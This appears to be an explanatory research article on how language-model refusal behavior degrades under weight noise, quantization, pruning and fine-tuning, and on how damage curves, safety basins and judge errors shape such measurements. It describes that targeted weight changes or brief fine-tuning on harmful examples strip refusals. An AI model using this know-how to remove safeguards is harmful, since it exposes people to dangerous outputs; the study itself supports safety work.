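# How Safe Behavior in Language Models Fails Under Internal Damage: Gradual Decline, Sudden Collapse and Trained Redundancy

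## Safe behavior, internal damage and two ways of failing

Developers train language models to behave safely, which includes refusing requests that could lead to serious harm, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. This safe behavior depends on numbers stored inside the model, which can change after training. Engineers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, and anyone with a copy of a model can train it further or edit it. Internal damage is any such change to the model, deliberate or not, as opposed to a change in the text a user types. Researchers want to know how much damage safe behavior can withstand, and whether it then fails gradually or suddenly.

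Two hypothetical models, A and B, both refuse 98 out of 100 harmful requests when intact. A researcher damages each of them in ten equal steps. Model A loses about ten refusals at every step. Model B still refuses 98 requests after the sixth step, but only 90 after the seventh and 4 after the eighth. By the tenth step, both models answer nearly every request. A refusal test on the intact models would not have shown this difference, and a researcher who stopped at the sixth step, when A refused only 38 requests, would have judged B far more robust.

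### What there is to damage

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that researchers often use for this work, has 32. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and neurons, small units that respond to patterns in a vector by adding to it. Heads and neurons affect one another mostly through the residual stream, the running vector at each position. They read from it and add their output to it, so every later layer can use the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

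Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each prompt, including the contents of the residual stream. A change to the weights affects every later conversation until somebody restores them, while a change to the activations lasts only as long as the interference does.

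### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its knowledge but no settled habit of refusing. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example conversations. Some of these pair a harmful request with a refusal, and each such example makes the refusing words more probable in similar contexts. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the weights to make the better answer more likely. Some developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgments and then train the language model to score well on it, while others train the language model on the comparisons directly. Refusal training changes the same weights that pretraining set and does not normally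 add a separate part for safety. A company may also run filters outside the model, which internal damage does not affect.

To test refusal, researchers give the model a fixed set of harmful requests, often a few hundred, and pass its answers to a judge model, a second language model instructed to decide whether each answer helps with the harm. The harmful-response rate is the share of requests that get a helpful answer. Papers often call it the attack success rate, even when no one has attacked the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), for example, reports this rate on HEx-PHI, a public set of harmful requests, alongside the model's scores on useful tasks.

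### Kinds of internal damage

Most work on broken safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. Internal damage can also weaken safe behavior, without a special prompt and perhaps without an attacker. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, noise in weights or activations, and hardware faults among the ordinary disturbances that may be enough to do this.

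Random damage affects parts of a model regardless of what they do. Researchers produce it by adding small random numbers to the weights or activations, and a hardware fault that flips bits in memory can have a similar effect. They have found that some models sit in a "safety basin", a region of possible weights within which random changes leave refusals intact.

Much other damage is a side effect of engineering. Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, by rounding each number to the nearest value on a coarser grid. Pruning sets weights or whole units to zero to save computation. Pruning methods typically keep the weights or units that matter for a sample of ordinary text, which may contain few or no harmful requests. Fine-tuning, or further training, shifts the weights toward a new task. It can do a great deal of damage even with harmless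 data. In one condition of *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a model answered 83% of harmful requests after training on 100 randomly chosen examples. When the researchers instead picked 100 examples whose gradients (the weight changes that each example would produce) conflicted least, the model still answered 54.2%.

Targeted damage is aimed at the parts of a model that a behavior depends on. In ablation, researchers remove a chosen component, or its output, and see what stops working. In activation steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs. For example, they may push against the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests and that refusal depends on. The choice of target can matter much more than the amount of damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a particular 3% of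 a model's weights destroyed its safe behavior, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. Surviving random damage is therefore weak evidence that a model's safe behavior would survive a targeted attack.

The same technique can cause accidental or deliberate damage. A company may fine-tune a model to improve its customer service, while someone else may fine-tune the same model to remove its refusals.

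### Damage curves

The dose *d* is the amount of damage, measured as the scale of the noise, the share of weights removed, the bits of precision lost or the number of training steps. *R*(*d*) is the share of harmful requests the model refuses at that dose. A damage curve plots *R*(*d*) against *d*.

A model shows graceful degradation, as model A does, if *R*(*d*) − *R*(*d* + δ) is small for every small increase δ in the dose. This definition follows ordinary engineering use. In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* (2025), a system degrades gracefully if its performance "decreases gradually as the number of failures increases, without abrupt collapse". A model shows cliff-edge degradation, as model B does, if *R*(*d*) stays close to *R*(0) up to some critical dose and then loses most of its value over a narrow range of doses.

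A model can also decline gradually and then collapse. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports an experiment that progressively masked critical neurons in two models that accept images as well as text. Their language grew gradually poorer, then broke down at step 5 of the masking in LLaVA-1.5 and at about step 1,200 in InstructBLIP. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose at least a thousandfold. The experiment measured fluency, not refusal, so it is evidence that capability can collapse suddenly too. For safe behavior, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites reports of models that stayed stable through several steps of fine-tuning and then failed quickly. If fine-tuning hit the safety-relevant weights only by chance overlap, the decline should have been smooth.

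Neither shape is better in every case. With graceful degradation, even mild damage removes some refusals, but tests can detect this small loss before it becomes a large one. Cliff-edge degradation leaves protection nearly intact up to the edge, so an operator who knew where the edge was and could stay well short of it might reasonably prefer model B. The danger is that an operator who doesn't know where the edge is gets no warning, because tests show no problem at any dose below the critical one.

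The damage curve for refusals also needs a second curve for capability, or performance on ordinary tasks, because a refusal count alone may not separate two kinds of failure. Heavy noise might make a model's output incoherent, so that it no longer refuses a question about explosives but its reply is useless. This is mainly a loss for the model's owner. A model that stops refusing but keeps its knowledge of chemistry will give a working answer, which puts other people at risk. Comparing the curves also helps with diagnosis. If both fall together, the damage was probably just large. If refusals fail at levels of damage that leave other abilities intact, they probably depend on fewer or more delicate parts of the model than those abilities do.

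### Where the idea of graceful degradation comes from

The idea comes partly from fault-tolerant engineering. Engineers in Prague built a fault-tolerant computer, SAPO, in the early 1950s, but Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, dates the systematic use of redundancy in computers to the early 1960s, when telephone exchanges and spacecraft needed more dependability than conventional designs could offer. Early designers measured reliability, the probability that a system functions properly throughout a given period. This measure treats a machine as either working or failed, which suited spacecraft that nobody could repair but suited multiprocessors poorly, because they can lose a processor and keep running with less capacity. For such "gracefully degrading systems", engineers proposed performability, which accounts for how much capability remains and what it is worth. Parhami adds that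 a claim of fault tolerance is meaningless unless it specifies the class of faults, and the same applies to any claim that a model's refusals are robust.

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modeled thought as the joint activity of many simple units, applied the idea of graceful degradation to neural networks. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues observed that brain damage tends to worsen performance gradually, with no single critical point. They expected the same of networks with distributed representations, in which many units help represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart tested this on a small network that linked 20 three-letter words to 20 sets of meaning features through a middle layer of 20 units. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. When they removed one middle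 unit at a time, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and losing a unit typically made several words slightly less reliable instead of deleting one. Adding random noise to every connection to the middle layer cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The damaged network then relearned much faster than it had first learned, and it improved even on words left out of the retraining.

These results show that the network tolerates a small loss, but testing one missing unit and one level of noise is not enough to draw a damage curve. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the complete meaning of a different word, so individual answers failed completely while the average declined gently. Refusal can behave the same way, because a model usually either helps with a given request or does not. Suppose that each harmful request has a margin, the amount of damage needed to make the model answer it instead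 of refusing. Refusals fail one after another if the margins vary widely, so the refusal rate declines gradually, but nearly all of them fail at once if the margins are close together, even though the change inside the model was smooth.

Later evidence on whether neural networks in general degrade gracefully is mixed. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks*, trained small networks with feedback connections on timing and flow-control tasks and found that performance fell gracefully as they damaged the connections. Work on neural hardware was less encouraging. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* concludes that neural structures "are not by definition fault tolerant" and that their tolerance depends heavily on the type of fault and on the information stored. (The term has a further meaning that can mislead here: McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton,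 in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, apply it to a memory that retrieves the right item from a partly wrong cue, which is tolerance of bad input.)

Even if the connectionists were right about what a network learns in its main training, refusal might be an exception, because developers add it late and with comparatively little data. One argument for this is the elasticity framework of Ji and colleagues, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes. In this framework each dataset on which a model has trained pulls the model back toward itself with a force

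F ∝ |D| · ΔKL

where |D| is the size of the dataset and ΔKL is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions lie from the distribution of that dataset. Pretraining data outweigh safety data by orders of magnitude, so the pull toward pretrained behavior is far stronger, and a model under further training should tend to rebound toward what it did before it learned to refuse. The argument is about further training, however. Random noise pulls toward no dataset in particular. The formula also says more about the direction of the drift than about whether the curve slopes or drops.

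Another reason for doubt is that a behavior learned late in training may occupy only a small part of the network. The connectionists expected separate modules for different kinds of work, with distributed representations inside each module, an arrangement Hinton and colleagues call "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Such a network can keep working after losing scattered units but lose a whole function when damage destroys the module responsible for it. The contrast between damaging a chosen 3% of weights and a random 3% is what one would expect if refusal were confined to a small part of the network, though it does not prove this.

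Ordinary refusal training also does little to spread the behavior across components. It rewards the model for refusing while all its parts are working, so a solution that relies on a few components earns the same reward as one with several backups. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, which used character recognition as its example, found that fault tolerance does not arise without a suitable learning scheme. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is one such scheme. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* argues that networks trained with dropout degrade gracefully when neurons fail. However, its experiments used a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained on a synthetic numerical task, so the results may not carry over to refusal in a model with billions of weights.

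## How the shape of failure is measured

Researchers estimate a damage curve from a limited number of tests. They choose which levels of damage to try, how many requests to send and how to judge the answers, and each choice can change the curve's apparent shape. A reported sudden collapse may therefore result from how the researchers measured it rather than from the model itself.

### Building a damage curve

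A damage curve needs a dose that researchers can vary in small steps. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, used random noise on four open models with seven or eight billion weights each. They drew a random direction *v*, a list of random numbers with one entry per weight, and moved the weights along it, computing

f(*d*) = S(θ + *d*·*v*)

where θ is the original set of weights, *d* the dose and S the harmful-response rate. Some layers have much larger weights than others, so they scaled *v* in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. A dose of 0.1 then changes every layer by a tenth of its own size, which makes doses comparable across models.

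Peng and colleagues took 20 steps along each axis and tested 80 harmful requests at every step. They used deterministic decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so a given damaged copy always answers a request the same way. One random direction may do unusually little harm, so researchers repeat the test with different random seeds, which produce different directions. Peng and colleagues tried eight directions on Llama 2 7B and found that the average of three was already close to the average of all eight. They checked this on only one model, and others may need more directions.

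The number of requests limits how small a change the curve can show. With 80 requests, each one changes the measured refusal rate by 1.25 percentage points. If the true refusal rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points, and it takes 400 requests to reduce that to 5. Even a model that refuses all 80 requests could have a true harmful-response rate of up to 3.7%, so refusal can decline slowly while the curve looks flat.

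Researchers should measure capability on the same damaged copies they use to measure safety, at the same doses. If they draw new noise for the capability test, a difference between the safety and capability curves may come from the change in noise.

### Three summary measures

The half-dose, *d*₅₀, is the dose at which half of the original safe behavior is gone, so that *R*(*d*₅₀) = *R*(0)/2. It measures how much damage a model withstands but not how suddenly it fails.

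The steepness at the half-dose measures suddenness:

*k* = −*d*₅₀ · *R*′(*d*₅₀) / *R*(0)

Here *R*′ is the slope of the curve. Multiplying it by *d*₅₀ and dividing by *R*(0) removes the units, so researchers can compare noise with pruning, for example. A straight decline from the intact model to zero refusals has a steepness of 0.5, and a sudden collapse has a much higher one.

The gap is the half-dose for capability minus the half-dose for safe behavior. A large positive gap is dangerous because the model can mostly stop refusing while it is still competent. Capability scores need a correction for guessing, since a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 25% on four-option questions. The half-dose for such a test is therefore the dose at which the score is halfway between the intact model's score and 25%.

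*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, at 15 levels of weight noise, which is enough detail to try this. The paper does not rescale the noise by layer, so its doses are not comparable with those of Peng and colleagues. The score was 0.88 for the intact model and still 0.74 at a noise level of 0.004. It then fell to 0.54, 0.45, 0.11 and 0 as the noise rose in steps of 0.0005. The half-dose is thus about 0.005. The drop between 0.0045 and 0.0055 gives a steepness of 2.4, nearly five times that of a straight decline. However, the interval just below the half-dose gives 1.0, and the one just above gives 3.9. So although the half-dose is fairly certain, the steepness is uncertain by a factor of almost four.

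### How a measure can create or hide a cliff

A simple model of refusal shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose that a harmful request has a refusal margin *m* and that damage *d* lowers it to *m* − *d*. If the model samples its answer at random according to its probabilities, its chance of refusing is

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*m* − *d*))

Under deterministic decoding, the model refuses whenever this chance is above one half, or equivalently when *d* is less than *m*. The table gives the refusal rate for two sets of requests, one where every request has a margin of 4 and one where the margins range evenly from 1 to 7.

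| Damage | All margins 4, deterministic | All margins 4, sampled | Margins 1 to 7, deterministic | Margins 1 to 7, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 83% | 78% |
| 4 | flips from 100% to 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |

When every request has a margin of 4, the refusal rate under deterministic decoding drops all at once at a dose of 4, even though the damage lowers the margins smoothly. Under sampling, the same damaged model's refusal rate declines gradually. When margins range from 1 to 7, the deterministic refusal rate falls in a straight line between doses of 1 and 7, although each request still switches abruptly from refusal to answer. The half-dose is about 4 in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish these shapes.

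Sampling and a varied set of requests have each made a cliff disappear here. To find out which is responsible, a researcher can plot the dose at which each request flips, and can sample several answers per request to estimate the chance of refusal. The researcher can also read the model's probabilities directly. The log-odds of refusal are *m* − *d*, which is a straight line with no cliff.

The example simplifies by treating an answer as one choice between refusing and helping, when a real model chooses hundreds of tokens in turn, and by assuming that damage lowers every margin at the same rate. Without these assumptions, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that if a test counts a success whenever a continuous score passes a threshold, the success rate can change sharply even when the distribution of the score changes smoothly.

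### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same problem arose earlier in research on model size. Some abilities, called emergent, seem to be missing from small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts an example in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

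Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of measure creates such jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only when all *L* tokens are right, accuracy is roughly *p*^*L*. For a five-token answer, increasing *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 59%. When they rescored the same arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. Using more test questions, they also found that small models performed above chance, which earlier tests had been too coarse to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

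A refusal test can have the same structure. Suppose a tester samples ten answers to each request and counts the request as refused only if all ten are refusals. In the example with every margin at 4, this rule lowers the half-dose from about 4 to about 1.6, although the model is the same. The strict rule may still be right, since a user who can ask ten times needs only one answer that complies.

Berti and colleagues later objected that Schaeffer and colleagues' count of wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They add that some of the smooth curves have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested Schaeffer and colleagues' claim on two multiple-choice exams, replacing accuracy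 with the probability the model gave to the correct answer and with the Brier score, a squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to improve sharply at a particular level of pretraining loss under both measures.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from random variation between training runs. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on the same mixture of data, a tenth of which was exam questions. The scores formed two clusters, one near zero, from copies that had not learned the answer format, and one at or above chance. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous loss. In a related experiment on addition, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, although a plot of one run per size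 could show a sudden jump.

This result matters for damage curves because averaging over seeds can hide sudden collapses. If ten noisy copies of a model each collapse suddenly at one of ten evenly spaced doses, the average declines in ten even steps, as model A did. Researchers should plot each seed's curve next to the average, because an operator runs only one damaged copy and its users are affected by how that copy fails.

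The dispute is not fully settled. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues describe, looked at thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition with model size on any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since some also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. The comparison with damage is also loose, because research on emergence compares models of different sizes or stages of training, while a damage curve follows a single trained model as it gets worse. In both cases, though, a cliff is better evidence of an abrupt internal change if it also appears in a continuous measure.

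### Pass-or-fail answers and likelihoods in damaged models

By this standard, many reported cliffs are weak evidence of sudden collapse. Chen and colleagues found flat-bottomed basins mainly when they scored damaged models' generated answers as pass or fail. When they instead measured the probabilities the models assigned to given answers (likelihoods), the same kind of damage produced smooth curves.

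Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a thresholding effect. If it came only from thresholds, noise inside the basin should be too weak to change which token is most probable, and the model's output should stay the same word for word. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack into a government database, then put the same request to nine noisy copies, all with deterministic decoding. The copies worded their answers differently, and one offered cybersecurity advice instead, but all refused. The researchers call this "semantic stability".

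The experiment shows that the noise was strong enough to change tokens, but it does not rule out a threshold on the choice between refusing and helping. In the worked example's terms, the choice between two polite phrasings may have a tiny margin while the choice to refuse has a large one, so noise could flip the first without changing the second. The test also used only one request. Measuring the probability of refusal at each dose, on many requests, would give better evidence of whether anything inside the model changes abruptly at the edge.

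The type of measure also affects the gap between safe behavior and capability. Peng and colleagues saw a step-like loss of refusals but a gradual loss of exam performance, and concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety. According to Chen and colleagues, Peng and colleagues measured exam performance by likelihood but refusals by generated answers. When Chen and colleagues scored mathematics, coding and general knowledge by generated answers, they found basins for all three. Comparing safe behavior with capability requires the same type of measure for both.

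A sudden collapse in safe behavior can be harmful even if it appears only because a gradual decline was scored pass-or-fail. A user who makes a harmful request either gets working instructions or does not, so pass-or-fail results are the better measure of harm at a given level of damage. A continuous measure is more useful as a warning, because it can fall while the model still refuses every test request.

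### Errors by the judge

Heavy damage can make a model produce incoherent text, which is neither a refusal nor help with a crime, but a judge with only two labels has to choose one. If the judge labels the text harmful, refusals seem to collapse at the dose where the model merely stops making sense. If the judge labels it safe, the harmful-response rate levels off or falls at high doses, and the model seems to recover. Results can vary widely between judges. In *Aligned but Fragile*, three judges put the harmful-response rate of the same heavily damaged model at 23%, 56% and 63%.

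The simplest judge is a program that searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as harmful. It therefore usually counts nonsense as harmful. Peng and colleagues, who used this method, also found the opposite error. A version of Llama 2 without safety training sometimes repeated its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, and the program mistook words in the prompt for a refusal. They chose keyword matching because an earlier study had found its results close to GPT-4's judgments, and they checked that their damaged models still wrote fluently where the harmful-response rate was high. In the jailbreak tests in *PandaGuard* (2025), however, a keyword judge consistently reported more harm than language-model judges did. Its agreement with them was between 0.07 and 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

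Language-model judges can also be unreliable. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight of them the same 900 answers to jailbreak prompts and the same four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 answers, Llama 3.1 8B labeled none as compliance, while the reference judge labeled 128, yet their labels matched on 78% of the answers because most were plain refusals. The smaller judges tended to label harmful instructions as evasion when the instructions appeared within a story or historical account. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge can detect harm, and Bin Safi recommends publishing the count for every label.

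Judges can also mistake harmful-sounding language for real help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites studies in which a large share of supposed jailbreak successes were invented or useless in practice. Damaged models may be especially prone to such answers, since they can lose the knowledge needed for a useful reply before they lose the ability to produce its tone.

A judge with a constant error rate would shift or compress the damage curve but keep its basic shape. But damage changes how a model writes, and style can affect a judge's error rate. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of an answer could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it passes as safe, by up to 0.24. Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful answers from an intact model and 29% from a damaged one. If the damaged model answers 60% of harmful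 requests, the measured rate will be 43%. The error grows with the amount of damage and makes a steep curve look shallow.

Labeling incoherent text separately removes much of the confusion, if researchers also say what they divide by. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) counted safe, unsafe and invalid answers from Llama 3 8B in ten languages. Its main judge found no invalid answers in English but 139 out of 335 in Javanese. The 33 unsafe Javanese answers are 10% of all the Javanese answers and 17% of the valid ones. For a damaged model, the unsafe share of all answers measures the harm it would do in use, while the unsafe share of valid answers is closer to its tendency to comply with harmful requests. Plotting refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers as three curves lets readers calculate both shares.

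### Choosing the doses

A threshold can lie anywhere between two neighboring tested doses. If Chen and colleagues had tested coding only at noise levels of 0, 0.003 and 0.007, they would have seen scores of 0.88, 0.80 and 0. These scores would fit either a steady decline from 0.003 onward or a sudden collapse anywhere between 0.003 and 0.007. *Aligned but Fragile* tested three levels of weight noise, and the harmful-response rate at the strongest level was still below 30% under all three judges. Those results show that noise weakens refusals, but the half-dose lies outside the tested range.

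Researchers should start with widely spaced doses, from no damage to a dose that eliminates both refusals and capability, and then add doses where the curve drops. Each new dose at the midpoint of the interval containing the drop halves the uncertainty about its location. They should report that location as an interval and use more requests and seeds near it, where chance has the most effect.

Some kinds of damage cannot be increased in small steps. Quantization, for example, removes whole bits of precision, and each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between the values that a number can be rounded to. Going from 4 bits to 3 therefore adds about 16 times as much rounding error as going from 8 to 7. A loss of refusals that looks sudden at 3 bits might look gradual when plotted against rounding error. Researchers can create intermediate levels of damage by quantizing only some of the layers,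 but the result then depends on which layers they choose.

The spacing of doses can also distort a measure of sharpness. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighboring points. Chen and colleagues' coding curve would score about 30. Adding more doses on the flat part of the curve would make the typical change smaller and raise the score without adding any information about the drop.

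### Random damage and the worst case

A curve for random noise shows what happens in typical directions, and more seeds make it more precise. Using 100,000 samples and a standard method for bounding an unknown proportion, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that, at one noise level, more than 90% of directions left the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B exactly unchanged. At twice that level, the lower bound fell to 65%.

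Random sampling is unlikely to find the worst-case direction, however many samples are drawn. In a space with *n* dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 1/√*n* of its length along any particular direction. For a model with eight billion weights, that is about 1/90,000, so random noise would have to be about 90,000 times as large as a deliberate change to push the model equally far in the most harmful direction.

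Chen and colleagues also searched for that direction by training a change of fixed size to do as much harm as possible. Every capability they measured had already collapsed at the smallest distance they tested, so the edge lies at a smaller distance. They prove a limit on the harm from any change of weights, based on how well a model tolerates random noise. But the proof applies to a model that receives fresh noise when it is used, and it covers distances so small that every fine-tuned model they measured lay beyond them.

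## Random noise in weights and activations

Random noise is the simplest kind of internal damage because it doesn't target any particular part of a model, but studies disagree about how refusal fails under it. Some find that refusals hold steady over a range of noise and then collapse. Others find that harmful answers increase at the mildest noise tested and again at each higher level. Studies have reported both patterns in Llama 3 8B.

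### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues mixed the weights of two versions of Llama 2 7B, one with pretraining only and one with safety training, in varying proportions. The harmful-response rate stayed the same for some distance around the safety-trained version, a region they named a "safety basin". So although a few harmful training examples can undo a model's refusals, not every small change to its weights makes it less safe.

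They then moved the weights of four models along random directions, with doses of up to 0.5, meaning noise half as large as each layer's own weights. Every model kept refusing near its original weights and stopped refusing completely farther away. Plotted against the dose in both directions, the harmful-response rate forms a basin, staying low and flat around the original weights and rising steeply on either side. The basin's depth and width differed between models. The shape also appeared when the researchers replaced their keyword search with Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and when they switched to requests covering eleven uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits.

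In sample answers along one such line, Llama 2 7B at a dose of −0.25 began a guide to creating computer viruses and also solved a simple budgeting problem. At +0.25, it refused to help with viruses but replied that the budgeting problem lacked information. At −0.5 and +0.5, it wrote nonsense in reply to both. Equal amounts of noise in opposite directions can therefore remove different abilities, and the edge of the basin may be closer on one side than on the other. The virus guide was fluent but poor, and its first step was to identify the needs of the people the reader was trying to help. The keyword search would still count it as harmful, so some of the measured collapse may consist of answers that would not help anyone commit a crime.

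Weight noise can also make a model safer. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts that earlier researchers had built against Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open model. Some slightly noisy copies resisted these prompts much better than the intact models did, probably because the prompts depended on details of the original weights. The evidence for Llama 2 is weak because the collection had only six successful prompts, and only four of them worked in this experiment. The researchers suggest adding noise before each answer as a crude defense, but note that attackers could design prompts that work on several noisy copies at once.

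### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). It averages the safety margin, which is the distance between the measured harmful-response rate and the worst possible rate of 100%:

VISAGE = E[100 − *S*(*d*)], over doses where *S*(*d*) < 100

Here *S*(*d*) is the harmful-response rate in percent at dose *d*, and E is the average over doses spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers calculate the score for three random directions and take the mean. A model that answers no harmful requests at any dose scores 100.

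| Model | Harmful-response rate when intact | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38% | 90.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19% | 85.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.0 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.4 |

An ordinary refusal test barely separates these models, since even the worst of them answers only one harmful request in 40. Their VISAGE scores span 13 points. The order changes as well, because Llama 2 has the lowest harmful-response rate but not the highest VISAGE score. (Another table in the same paper gives Vicuna 73.3, which would leave it in last place.)

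But the ranking depends on the system prompt. Llama 3 came without one, so the researchers gave it Llama 2's, which tells the model to avoid harmful and illegal content. With no system prompt, Llama 3 scored 81.1 and Llama 2 scored 80.7. When Mistral and Vicuna also received Llama 2's prompt, they swapped places in the ranking, with Mistral scoring 73.7 and Vicuna 81.6. The score of an earlier version of Mistral 7B changed most, falling from 74.1 to 20.8 when the researchers removed its default prompt. A safety basin therefore depends on both the model and its system prompt, so an operator who changes the prompt may also change how much damage the model can withstand.

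Applied as written, the formula also leaves out every dose at which the model answers all the harmful requests. A model that refuses everything at half of the doses and nothing at the other half therefore scores 100. If it instead refused one request out of 80 at each of the bad doses, those doses would count and the score would fall to about 51, although the model would be slightly safer. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth. An operator needs to know the width, the range of doses over which the model stays safe, to avoid the doses at which safety fails. Peng and colleagues propose separate measures of width for future work.

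They also propose using VISAGE to predict how well a model will keep its refusals during later training. To support this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna on harmful examples. After ten examples, Llama 2 answered 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama 2, which has the higher VISAGE score, did slightly better each time, but two models are weak support for the prediction, and neither remained safe.

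### Basins and model size

Chen and colleagues found basins for refusal, general knowledge, mathematics and coding in three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. In their account, pretraining produces a broad basin for basic language ability, and later training creates smaller basins near it for particular skills. The safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral. This suggests that moderate noise could make a Mistral model lose its refusals while it still answers ordinary questions well. In models that also accept images, the ability to read text in a picture survived the most noise, while safe behavior and more complex reasoning had narrower basins.

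Larger models tended to have wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no recognizable basin, and its performance changed smoothly as the noise increased. The 7-billion-weight model had a clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model had one nearly twice as wide. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues conjecture that large models have more weights than their tasks require, so many nearby settings work equally well, and that the randomness of training tends to push models toward such flat regions. Part of the trend might also come from differences in the size of individual weights, because Chen and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every layer. Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer, so their comparison of the two Llama models avoids this problem.

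The plots make the basins look flatter and more alike than the raw scores do. Chen and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from 0 at its best to 1 at its worst, which hides differences in the starting level. In the raw scores for Qwen2.5-7B, safety stayed at 1 up to a noise level of 0.001, and mathematics and general knowledge were constant up to 0.0015. Coding, however, was declining before its main collapse, so a basin is not always flat.

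Chen and colleagues' statistical test found that more than 90% of random directions left this model's safety score unchanged at a noise level they give as 0.01. That level is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where the safety score is constant only up to 0.001 and coding performance has fallen to zero by 0.006. The description of the test mentions levels only up to 0.003. The 0.01 figure may be in a different unit or may be an error. The test is good evidence that most random directions behave alike, but it is not good evidence of how far the basin extends.

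### Random, trained and worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues compared random directions with the worst-case direction and with the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. They scaled the other changes to the same length as the random noise so that they could plot all the curves on one axis.

The worst-case curves had no flat floor at all. The fine-tuning curves lay between the extremes, depending on the training data:

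- Toward a later official version of Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers assume was trained on data similar to the original, the curves looked like those for random noise.
- Toward a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, the basin was narrower and its walls were steeper.
- Toward a version trained for ten steps on harmful requests and compliant answers, refusals collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up as well as they did under random noise.

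Further training on insecure code gave a similar result. The safety basin was much narrower in the direction of that training than in the direction of training on secure code, but the basin for general knowledge was equally wide in both directions.

A model that has lost every ability cannot help anyone do harm, so the direction that damages the model most is not the most dangerous one for people.

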